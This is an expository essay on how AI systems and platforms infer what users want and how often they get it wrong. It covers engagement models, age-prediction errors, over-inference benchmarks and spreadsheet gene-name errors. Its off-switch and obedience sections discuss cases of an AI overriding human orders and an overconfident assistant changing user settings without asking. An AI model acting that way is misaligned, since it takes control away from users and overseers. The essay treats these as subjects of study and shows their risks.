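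Under a further condition, the error is limited. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more rewarding must never cause someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the person's real goal, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average gap between how the person behaves and how the model predicts they behave. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

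where $c$ is larger when choices distinguish more sharply between goals. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error. Experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a lunar-landing game supported this more hopeful result.

Hong and colleagues set aside the ambiguity that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann by assuming that a single goal fits the data best. Their result still gives designers good reason to improve their models of people. It is less reassuring when a user has never opened the menu, because the user has made no choice that the model could be slightly wrong about.

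### Impulsive and considered wants

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes revealed preferences from considered ones. Revealed preferences are the choices people make among the options they notice. Considered preferences are the choices they would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. The user who never opened the menu lacked information, and the woman watching videos at one in the morning may lack self-control.

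Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of self-control on media platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. They count only the considered self's benefit as the user's real benefit, which is itself a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The model has four quantities:

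- $\bar v$ is the average value of a video to the considered self, while that self is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- $q$ is the chance, after each video, that the considered self wants another.
- $p$ is the chance that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next video, whatever the considered self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

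On average, the considered self wants $1/(1-q)$ videos. Impulse then keeps the user watching for another $p/(1-p)$, which have no value and still take up time. The expected number of videos $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the expected benefit of a visit is negative, the considered self stays away. With $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$, a platform might try these versions of its feed.

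| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, making the feed interesting for longer doubles both viewing and benefit, while making it harder to leave doubles viewing but halves the benefit. A platform that measures only viewing can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to leave, viewing keeps rising until the user suddenly quits. Under these assumptions, a person who watches a great deal and then deletes their account is behaving consistently.

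Kleinberg and colleagues also proved, more generally, that when the content people use most differs from the content that benefits them most, the most-used content must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. The second can happen without impulsiveness. Someone who needs to fix a tap may watch six instructional videos because the platform didn't show them one short video that would have been enough. A chat assistant that took three messages to give an answer that would fit in one would look more engaging for the same reason.

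The platform in this model is designed to help its users and goes wrong only because it treats what they do as what they want. Advertising income could make the problem worse, but the platform would make the same mistake without it.

High engagement can still mean that users benefit. If no content is very moreish (hard to stop consuming) and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill. They suggest that platforms find out which kind of content they have by asking people how long they meant to stay. In the table, users of the harder-to-leave feed would say they meant to watch about 5 videos, but they would watch 10.

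They don't recommend simply minimising that gap, because a user who never visits has no gap. Some content is also both harder to stop watching and more valuable, so the best feed may lead to some viewing that people regret. The model is theoretical and can't show how common these problems are, but it does show that a platform can't detect them from viewing time alone.

### Keeping the goal uncertain

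Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, conclude from this ambiguity that a machine should stay uncertain about a person's goal and leave the person able to correct it. They formalise this as an assistance game, the framework that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for REVOIR. The machine's score depends on a goal that only the person knows, so the machine can score higher by treating orders, answers and objections as information about that goal.

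*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether such a machine would let a person turn it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but doesn't know whether $U$ is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

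A human who knows $U$ and chooses perfectly will allow the action only if it helps. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it is uncertain whether $U$ is positive or negative. It accepts the human's decision because that decision is good evidence about what the human wants, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obeying the off switch.

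The same reasoning applies to a chat assistant that is considering a change to someone's settings. Suppose the change is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.4.$$

If the assistant proposes the change and waits, the user rejects it in the bad case, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. Now suppose the true probability is still 0.8, but the assistant wrongly estimates it as 0.99.

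| | The assistant estimates 0.80 | The assistant estimates 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of acting at once | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Expected value of proposing and waiting | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Gain from waiting | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Gain from waiting, if a proposal costs 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.03 |

When the penalty for asking is 0.05, the overconfident assistant makes the change without asking. It expects a result worth 0.97, but the user gets 0.4 on average. Asking would have given them 0.75. The assistant that mistook an unopened menu for a preference became about 99% sure after only two sessions.

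If the assistant makes the change silently, the user has no chance to object. Even an assistant that announces a change and waits may learn little if most people miss the announcement. Suppose the assistant goes ahead unless someone complains, and only 10% of the users who would object notice the announcement. Waiting is then worth $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times (-2) = 0.44$, hardly better than acting at once.

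Silence is also weak evidence that a user approves of a change. Suppose a change has an 80% chance of being good, and the user would notice and complain about a bad one only 10% of the time. If the user doesn't complain, the probability that the change is good rises to only $0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9) \approx 82\%$. An assistant that assumed users always notice and complain about bad changes would raise it to 100% and have no further reason to ask. Requiring the user to click to approve a change avoids this problem, though people may click without reading.

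### When the machine stops deferring

The off-switch result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a fairly good idea of what to do and the toddler doesn't.

The calculation also changes with a less extreme user, one who makes the wrong decision about the settings change 10% of the time, whether the change is good or bad. If the assistant correctly estimates a 0.8 probability that the change is good, waiting is worth 0.68, well above the 0.4 from acting. If it estimates 0.99, it calculates a value of 0.89 for waiting and 0.97 for acting. It then acts without asking, even if asking causes no inconvenience, because it expects more harm from the user's mistakes than from its own.

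*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a somewhat different model. If the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even then it may not.

Designers can't solve this by making every system very uncertain about what users want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A chat assistant that treated every setting as an open question would also be less useful. The assistant needs an accurate measure of its uncertainty, which is hard to get for the reasons given in the arguments about planners and menus.

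*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a case for sometimes overriding people. In the paper's setup, a human gives a series of orders, and a robot uses them to learn how much the human cares about various features of an outcome. If the human makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, a robot that follows its best estimate of the human's preferences does better on average than one that follows every order.

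But the result can reverse if the robot's model omits something the human cares about. Suppose an assistant considers speed and accuracy but not privacy. A user tells it to forget a conversation about her health, even though remembering it would make later answers faster and more accurate. No combination of speed and accuracy could justify her order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than robots that simply followed orders.

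Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a richer model of what people might care about.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a while and checks how often its own model would have chosen the same action after a single order. With the estimation method they recommend, the actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the results of the others. An assistant could run a similar test on a new user's instructions before acting on its guesses, though real instructions are much messier than the simulated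 orders.

All of this concerns settings meant to serve the user. When a system restricts someone who may be a minor or may intend harm, it can't lift the restriction just because that person objects. An assistance game could still guide the system if someone else, such as a parent or a reviewer at the company, could overrule it. That person would need to know enough about the case to judge it better than the classifier, and an assistance game can't guarantee that.

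### Are preferences the right target?

Even a perfect account of what someone likes might not show how to treat them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people have preferences about their preferences. A film is a guilty pleasure, for example, when someone enjoys it but wishes they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that learned only that he dislikes mushrooms would keep them away from him, which would help preserve a dislike he wants to lose.

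Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders tell people what they have inferred. If a film service has concluded that someone likes musicals from the 1970s, it can tell them so, and if they disagree, it would treat the musicals they watched as an anomaly rather than a new taste. Letting people object in this way could reveal mistakes that observing behaviour alone wouldn't. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might also change what people wish they liked. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

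*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, and that an AI assistant should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on. A human tutor, for example, doesn't write a student's essay just because the student would prefer it that night, and can refuse without a theory of the student's impulsive and considered selves.

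For some settings, norms of this kind would remove the need to guess what the user wants. An assistant could keep medical details out of its long-term memory unless the user asked it to store them, just as a good receptionist wouldn't repeat them to the next caller. It wouldn't have to estimate how much each user values privacy, so a model of the user's preferences that left privacy out could do less damage. Norms can also justify a restriction the user doesn't want. For example, a pharmacist asks every customer for a prescription when a drug requires one, including customers who seem honest.

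Norms still leave many choices open. A good waiter follows the norms of the job but has to find out what each customer wants to eat, and no norm of assistance determines whether a particular person wants shorter answers. People also disagree about what a role requires. One user may expect an assistant to act like a tutor and another like a secretary, and if neither tells it which, the assistant has to guess from their behaviour. Zhi-Xuan also worked on REVOIR, which infers what users mean, and so seems to see a place for both approaches.

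## How often inferences about users are wrong

To measure how often an assistant guesses wrong about users, researchers need something to check its guesses against. They can check a guess about someone's age against a date of birth, and they can find out whether someone owns a dog. But when a news app guesses that a reader likes politics, they can only check what the reader says and does, and those often conflict.

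### Interests people select and articles they open

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the news categories that users of a mobile news app selected as interests with the articles they opened. The app's records from January to June 2026 included both kinds of information for 698 users.

For 77% of them, the category they opened most was one they had selected. That looks like good agreement, but much of it is chance. When Park shuffled the selections, so that each user's clicks were paired with another person's interests, about 62% still matched. A single category received 69% of all clicks in the app, so anyone who had selected it was likely to match. Measured from this starting point, the real selections covered

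$$\frac{77.2 - 61.5}{100 - 61.5} \approx 41\%$$

of the distance between chance and a perfect match.

Park also compared each user's whole list of selected categories with the three they opened most, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. If someone selects politics, science, health and sport but mostly opens articles on politics, business and celebrities, the lists share one category out of six, an overlap of 0.17. The average overlap across the 698 users was 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling.

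Some of this low overlap comes from the measure. A user who selects ten categories can't score above 0.3, because only three clicked categories count. Many users had also opened very few articles. The average was 0.30 among users with at least five clicks and 0.31 among those with at least ten, so a longer record helped at first and then made little difference.

A company could therefore report the same data on 698 people as 77% agreement or as an overlap of 0.23. Neither number is an error rate, because a mismatch between people's selections and their clicks doesn't show which better reflects what they want.

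### When words and clicks disagree

Suppose a user selected science but mostly opens celebrity news. Her selection may be out of date, which Park couldn't check because the app stored only the current version of each profile. She may open celebrity stories on impulse and wish she didn't. Both records could also be right if she reads about science in a magazine and uses the app for gossip.

The layout of the app affects clicks too. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections and 14% through category pages, where a user picks a topic before picking an article. The app gives each category a weight in a user's profile, which the user can adjust. The category that people opened most had an average weight of 0.195 when they clicked through category pages, but 0.122 when they clicked through headlines. Headline clicks are probably a weaker sign of a reader's interests than category clicks,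 because they depend more on the day's news.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. Quality was measured by the reliability of the source, as rated by the company NewsGuard. Asked to explain the gap, the participants mostly blamed feeds that rank posts by engagement. When they arranged a feed for a fictional person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement.

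This is some evidence for trusting what people say. But people may choose reading for someone else that is worthier than what they would enjoy themselves. Also, a source's rating doesn't show whether a particular post was accurate.

The interviews can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. But of the 38 people who passed the other recruitment checks, all but four showed the gap. That suggests it is common among young people who get news from social media, though 38 paid survey-takers are a small and unusual sample.

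### Personal details from three facts

Personal details allow a stricter test, because researchers can control what a system knows about someone. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) built a benchmark, MirageBench, from 150 fictional people. Each had a profile of 15 details, such as job, hobbies, diet and living situation, but the researchers gave the model being tested only three facts. For example, one user worked as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, had gone rock climbing the previous weekend and had a cat that knocked over their coffee.

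The model then did six tasks for each person, from choosing a birthday gift to describing their home. A separate model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into individual claims about the user and sorted them into four groups:

- Grounded claims restate a fact, such as that the user enjoys rock climbing.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further, such as that someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
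- Stereotyped claims apply a belief about a group to one person, such as that a software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the facts, such as that the climber wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure.

Sun and colleagues counted stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference, which means asserting something about a user that the evidence doesn't support. Across 143,616 claims from 12 models, the over-inference rate averaged about 42%, ranging from 35% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Newer and larger models generally had lower rates.

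The task made a bigger difference than the model.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotyped | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 27% | 20% | 38% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22% | 38% | 9% | 31% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26% | 35% | 10% | 29% |
| Write a dating profile | 34% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
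| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40% | 33% | 9% | 18% |

A model can choose a gift for a climber from the fact that they climb, but none of the three facts it was given describes a living room. In letters of recommendation, the models used few stereotypes but invented a great deal, because a convincing letter mentions achievements at work and they had been given none.

### Is 42% a fair figure?

Several of the tasks encourage models to make things up. A user who asks a model to describe what it thinks their home looks like is asking for a guess, and may be amused by a wrong one. The instruction to be "specific and personalized", which every model received, also discourages models from admitting that they don't know. The rates of 27% for gifts and 39% for weekend plans are probably closer to what happens when someone asks an assistant for ordinary help, but even those requests included unusually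 little information.

The scoring was also strict. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary and the answer mentioned that the user was planning a trip, the judge could count this as fabricated because none of the three facts mentioned travel, though a user would hardly call it a mistake. Sun and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a system has no direct access to what a user intends, but they accept that it makes the rates for such tasks an upper limit.

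Correct guesses also counted as over-inference if the model had no evidence for them. For example, the claim that the software engineer liked science fiction would count even if it matched the hidden profile. This is a reasonable test of whether a model keeps to its evidence, since a real assistant can't look at a hidden profile. But the share of claims that were false could be much lower than 42%.

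The difference between over-inferences and false claims affects which group seems worst off. One third of the fictional people fitted common stereotypes, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another third defied them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The models over-inferred in 45% of their claims about people who fitted stereotypes and 37% of their claims about people who defied them. But stereotyped guesses are more likely to be true of people who fit the stereotypes, so those who defy them may well receive more false claims despite the lower over-inference rate.

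Claude, the judge, seems fairly reliable. One person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude on whether a claim was unsupported in 95% of cases. The person was stricter than Claude, rejecting as unsupported 14 of 100 claims that Claude had called reasonable and accepting only 6 of the 200 that Claude had called unsupported. If those proportions held for the whole benchmark, the average rate of unsupported claims would rise to about 46%. A judge from another company would be a useful check, because Anthropic made both the judge and one of the better-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.6.

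The models did far better when asked directly what they could infer from the three facts and why. Claude found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts unsupported claims and the other counts incorrect ones. Still, a model's caution seems to depend heavily on the request. A memory system that asks for supported facts might store fewer invented ones than a system that saves everything in a dating profile.

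### Can models report their own over-inference?

Asking a model to check its own claims may not reliably identify over-inference. After each task, Sun and colleagues had the model sort its claims into the same four groups. Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge classed 49% of them that way, the highest share. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58% of its claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's 43%.

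Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. This estimate is very uncertain because there are so few models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to +0.06. Much of the pattern also comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and without them the correlation would be only about −0.33.

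A likely explanation is that some models label claims more strictly than others. A model that labels nearly every claim reasonable will report little over-inference and may also write less carefully. So developers shouldn't choose between models by comparing their self-reports, even if the reversal turns out to be weaker than −0.60.

The reports were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model reported more over-inference in the answers where the judge had found more. When one answer was picked from the half with more over-inference and one from the half with less, the model's own reports had a 58% to 83% chance of ranking them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For most of the models, that is good enough to help select doubtful claims for a second check, but not to replace the check.

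### A small test of memory

A user can see and delete an invented detail in a dating profile, but one stored in an assistant's memory may affect later answers without the user seeing it. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which models kept a structured memory of two fictional people over eight rounds of conversation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred details about each person after the first round and 125 after the last. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 105 after the last round. The five models whose memories grew fastest lost between 0.4% and 5% of their stored details from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 inferred early on that one person led an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept that description after the person mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

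The pilot is weak evidence about how much real assistants store, because it had only two people and the prompt allowed models to remove an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. It also counted inferred details without checking how many were unsupported. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them had the same prompt. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, stored about 15 details throughout and replaced most of them each round. This kept its memory short, but an assistant that did this could lose facts it needs to keep, such as a user's allergies.

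### Cues that change an answer

A model can also act on a guess about a user without stating it, which leaves no claim to check. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with pairs of conversations. In one, the user's messages contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. The other covered the same topics with neutral details. Both ended with the same request for five films.

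Yan and colleagues ran 50 matched conversations for each of nine groups on five fairly small models. They measured how much the plots of the suggested films differed between versions, and how many of the films were associated with the group. Depending on the model, the cues significantly changed the suggestions for four to seven of the nine groups. Cues associated with Black users and with children affected all five models, while cues associated with white users affected none.

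One possible reason is that the models' usual suggestions are already close to what they would offer a user they took to be white. If so, comparing each answer with the model's default would miss some of the stereotyping.

The experiment measured how often cues changed an answer, but not how often the change was a mistake. Someone who mentions playground games may be a child who is happy with family films or a teacher who wants a thriller. Telling a model to ignore demographics isn't a reliable fix, since Yan and colleagues found that this instruction occasionally increased stereotyping.

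Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked for a similar effect in ChatGPT, using the older model GPT-4o. They gave one account four opinions typical of US Republican voters and another account four typical of Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

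The answers for the Republican persona used the words "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more often. This happened whether the opinions were in the custom instructions, which a user writes, or in the memory that ChatGPT compiles. The study used eight questions, and answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is. The personas were also invented, with opinions that fitted a party. A real person who opposes gun control may care a great deal about climate policy, and would be a better test of whether the guess is right.

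Users would have found it hard to predict what ChatGPT would store about them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated the four statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored nothing. During a longer discussion of abortion, it stored a memory after eight prompts. It then saved a single sentence about diversity programmes immediately.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

Age should be the easiest of these guesses to check, because everyone has a true age. OpenAI says the signals it uses to estimate age include the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The system also considers the user's stated age.

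All of these signals are indirect. A nurse who opened an account last month, uses it after night shifts and asks about her son's algebra homework may look a lot like a teenager. OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer version when it isn't confident about a user's age, so she could get that version despite being an adult.

The consequences of mistaking an adult for a teenager have grown. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version launched in August that, besides limiting sensitive content, reminds users to take breaks and can redirect them to guided study when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. An adult at evening classes who asks for a quick solution could get a series of questions instead.

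When a new prediction moves an adult's account to the teenage version, the owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account settings show the current category. The proof an adult must provide to reverse the change varies by country, and users in Italy may need both a selfie and an identity document. Persona, the company that runs the check, deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI.

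TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults, including some paying subscribers, had been placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT. Some objected to verifying their age at all, and one threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints show that the mistake happens but not how often, because a service as large as ChatGPT would produce plenty of complaints even if its error rate were very low.

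Predictions can also change, so an adult who passes today may fail later. Suppose the system made a new prediction every month, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly flagging an adult. If those mistakes were independent, about 11% of adults would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the system would probably flag the same adults repeatedly because of their habits, so fewer people would be affected. Even so, the error rate for a single prediction would understate how many adults eventually have to verify their age.

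### The error rates that are public

OpenAI's announcement and help page on age prediction give no error rates, though the help page says the system is "not perfect". The best public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises that report, the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would get the adult version. Sherwood News also gives the 12% figure, but its source is the same Journal report.

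The 12 million figure may be too high, because teenagers who state their real age get the teenage version without any prediction. The 12% rate may also have changed since March. More importantly, the rate counts only minors mistaken for adults, so it doesn't show how many adults OpenAI restricts. A system that labelled every user a minor would have a rate of 0% even though it restricted every adult.

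Age verification can't easily show how often the system is wrong. If OpenAI counted the adults who proved their age, it would miss those who refused, gave up or never noticed the restrictions. It would also miss minors whom the system classified as adults, since nobody has asked them to verify. To measure both kinds of error, the company needs a sample of users whose ages it knows from another source and whose habits resemble those of other users.

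OpenAI has started to publish tests of how its models handle sensitive topics under its rules for teenagers. Those tests can show whether the teenage version behaves as intended, but not whether the right people are using it.

### How a good classifier can be wrong about most people it flags

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and, as in the earlier example, 5% of them belong to minors. Its classifier again detects 90% of the minors, close to the reported figure for ChatGPT, but wrongly flags only 5% of the adults, half the earlier rate. It flags 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, so just over half of the people who get the restricted version still shouldn't have it.

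The overall error rate is a poor measure of how well the classifier detects minors. The classifier makes 52,500 mistakes per million users, so it is right 94.75% of the time. A program that labelled everyone an adult would be right 95% of the time but would detect no minors.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the mix of minors and adults being classified. Suppose half of the minors state their real age and go straight to the restricted version. The classifier then has 25,000 minors left to find and flags 22,500 of them. It still flags 47,500 adults, so 68% of its flags are wrong, even though it tells minors from adults as well as before.

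An average error rate can also hide which adults are misclassified most often. Suppose a tenth of adults have new accounts, late hours or an interest in school subjects. If the classifier flags 41% of them and 1% of other adults, it flags 5% of adults overall. A researcher who tested it only on typical adults would measure an error rate of 1%, but the night-shift nurse would have a 41% chance of getting the wrong version.

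None of this proves that the service should stop using the classifier. There are two obvious alternatives, and both have costs.

| Policy | Minors left unrestricted | Adults restricted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nobody | 50,000 | 0 | 95% |
| Use the classifier | 5,000 | 47,500 | 94.75% |
| Restrict everybody | 0 | 950,000 | 5% |

Let $k$ be how many times worse it is to leave a minor unrestricted than to restrict an adult. The classifier does less harm than restricting nobody if

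$$5{,}000k + 47{,}500 < 50{,}000k,$$

which is true when $k$ is above about 1.06. It does less harm than restricting everybody when $k$ is below about 180. Accuracy alone would favour restricting nobody, but if missing a minor is ten times as bad as restricting an adult, the classifier is easily the best of the three policies. A quick way for adults to prove their age strengthens the case for it by reducing the harm of a wrong flag, although it does little for those who would rather cancel their subscription than upload a selfie.

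## Whether errors fade or accumulate

An error rate such as 5% describes a single guess, but an assistant makes many guesses about the same person. One answer may depend on several guesses, and an error in any of them can spoil it. A wrong label can also persist and affect many later answers. In a feedback loop, the setting a system has chosen shapes the evidence it uses to judge that setting, so the system can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

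### Chains of guesses

Suppose an assistant has to judge what a request is about, which stored facts matter, which model should answer, how long to reason and how to word the reply. If each of these five judgments is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$).

If each of the five stages fails on 5% of requests, the share that goes through without a mistake can be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how much the failures overlap. If all five stages fail on the same requests, perhaps because those requests are ambiguous, the other 95% go through without a mistake. If no two stages fail on the same request, only 75% do. Overlap therefore reduces the number of requests affected, but it concentrates the harm on the same few people, who get the wrong model, the wrong memories and the wrong tone all at once.

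The result also depends on how the developer measured the 95%. If testers gave each stage correct input from the stages before it, the whole chain is right 77% of the time even if the stages' errors aren't independent, because the chance that every stage is right is the product of each stage's accuracy when the earlier stages were right. If the developer measured the stages in the running system, earlier mistakes probably caused some of the later ones, and the whole chain is right more than 77% of the time.

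A mistake doesn't always ruin the answer. A model that receives an irrelevant memory may ignore it. A later stage may also catch an earlier error, though this is hard if that stage receives only a label.

### One label, many answers

Claude's fallback to a weaker model is a well-documented example of a setting that persists. Anthropic explains that when a check flags a request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 and a weaker model takes over, the model picker stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Something the user never typed, such as a stored memory, may have triggered the flag.

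Suppose the check wrongly flags 1% of messages, and a conversation has 20 of them. If each flag affected only one answer, the weaker model would write 1% of the answers by mistake. If the switch lasts until the end and the user never reverses it, the share is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left(1-0.99^k\right) \approx 10\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how persistence can turn a classifier's 1% error rate into a 10% error rate for the user.

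Switching back may not help for long, because the same safeguards may act again if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic says that editing the message before retrying often helps. A trigger in the assistant's memory could be harder to get rid of, because it might carry over into a new conversation, and the user would have to work out which stored detail was responsible.

Some persistence makes sense in a safeguard, since a person with harmful intent could otherwise return to the stronger model with the next message. A mistaken flag in Claude's fallback lasts, but it doesn't reinforce itself. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the weaker model's answers count as evidence that the flag was right, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

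### How spreadsheets turned genes into dates

The best field data on silent wrong guesses that stay in place comes from genetics. When someone enters SEPT2, the symbol for the gene septin 2, Microsoft Excel converts it to the date 2 September, and it converts MARCH1 to 1 March. The identifier 2310009E13 looks like a number in scientific notation, so Excel changes it to 2.31E+13. Researchers first described the problem in 2004.

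Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the Excel files attached to papers that 18 journals published from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in such files, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names, which the researchers confirmed by opening every suspect file. The journal that had published the original warning had errors in 13.8% of its papers with gene lists.

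A later survey, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), found a higher rate, with converted names in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. It covered far more journals, and its software also recognised a kind of damage that the earlier search had missed, so the higher rate doesn't show that scientists had become more careless. The missed damage occurs when someone changes the format of a converted cell to text. Because Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, the cell then shows a number such as 42615, which stands for 2 September 2016, instead of the original SEPT2.

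In the later survey, the share of affected papers was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020. The 2016 paper had attracted plenty of attention, so publicity seems to have done little to reduce the errors. Abeysooriya and colleagues point out that the errors happen silently and can sit among thousands of rows, so $d$, the chance of noticing a wrong guess in the autocorrect formula, is close to zero. Even errors in obvious positions were sometimes missed, as Ziemann and colleagues found several in the first few lines of a file.

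The damage depends partly on what else the file contains. In 166 of the 987 affected files in the first survey, nothing else identified the genes. In the others, a careful reader could work out the original name from an accession number or a position on the genome. If an assistant stores "prefers short answers" without the messages that led to this guess, its user, like a reader of those 166 files, can't recover the original information from what was stored.

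Some scientists argue that converted gene names rarely affect a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of a wider reliance on spreadsheets, where other errors are just as hard to find. Researchers also reuse gene lists, so a wrong name can spread into databases. This spread comes from people copying files rather than from a feedback loop, because Excel applies the same conversion rule every time, whatever the result.

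The committee that names human genes eventually changed some names to suit the software, replacing SEPT1 with SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 with MARCHF1. Many other species still had vulnerable names, and Abeysooriya and colleagues counted 1,544 such names across 104 groups of organisms. LibreOffice, a free rival to Excel, stopped converting gene symbols. Excel users still couldn't turn the conversion off in 2021, but Microsoft has since added a setting that lets them. The setting helps people who know about the problem, but it doesn't repair the files they have already published.

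### Growing sure without learning

Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a user wants short answers, so it gives short answers and waits for complaints. It assumes users who want short answers will stay silent in 90% of sessions, and users who want long answers in 70%. In fact, both kinds stay silent in 90%.

Each silent session multiplies the assistant's odds by $0.9/0.7$. After ten of them, the odds are

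$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^{10} \approx 18.5,$$

which is a probability of 95%.

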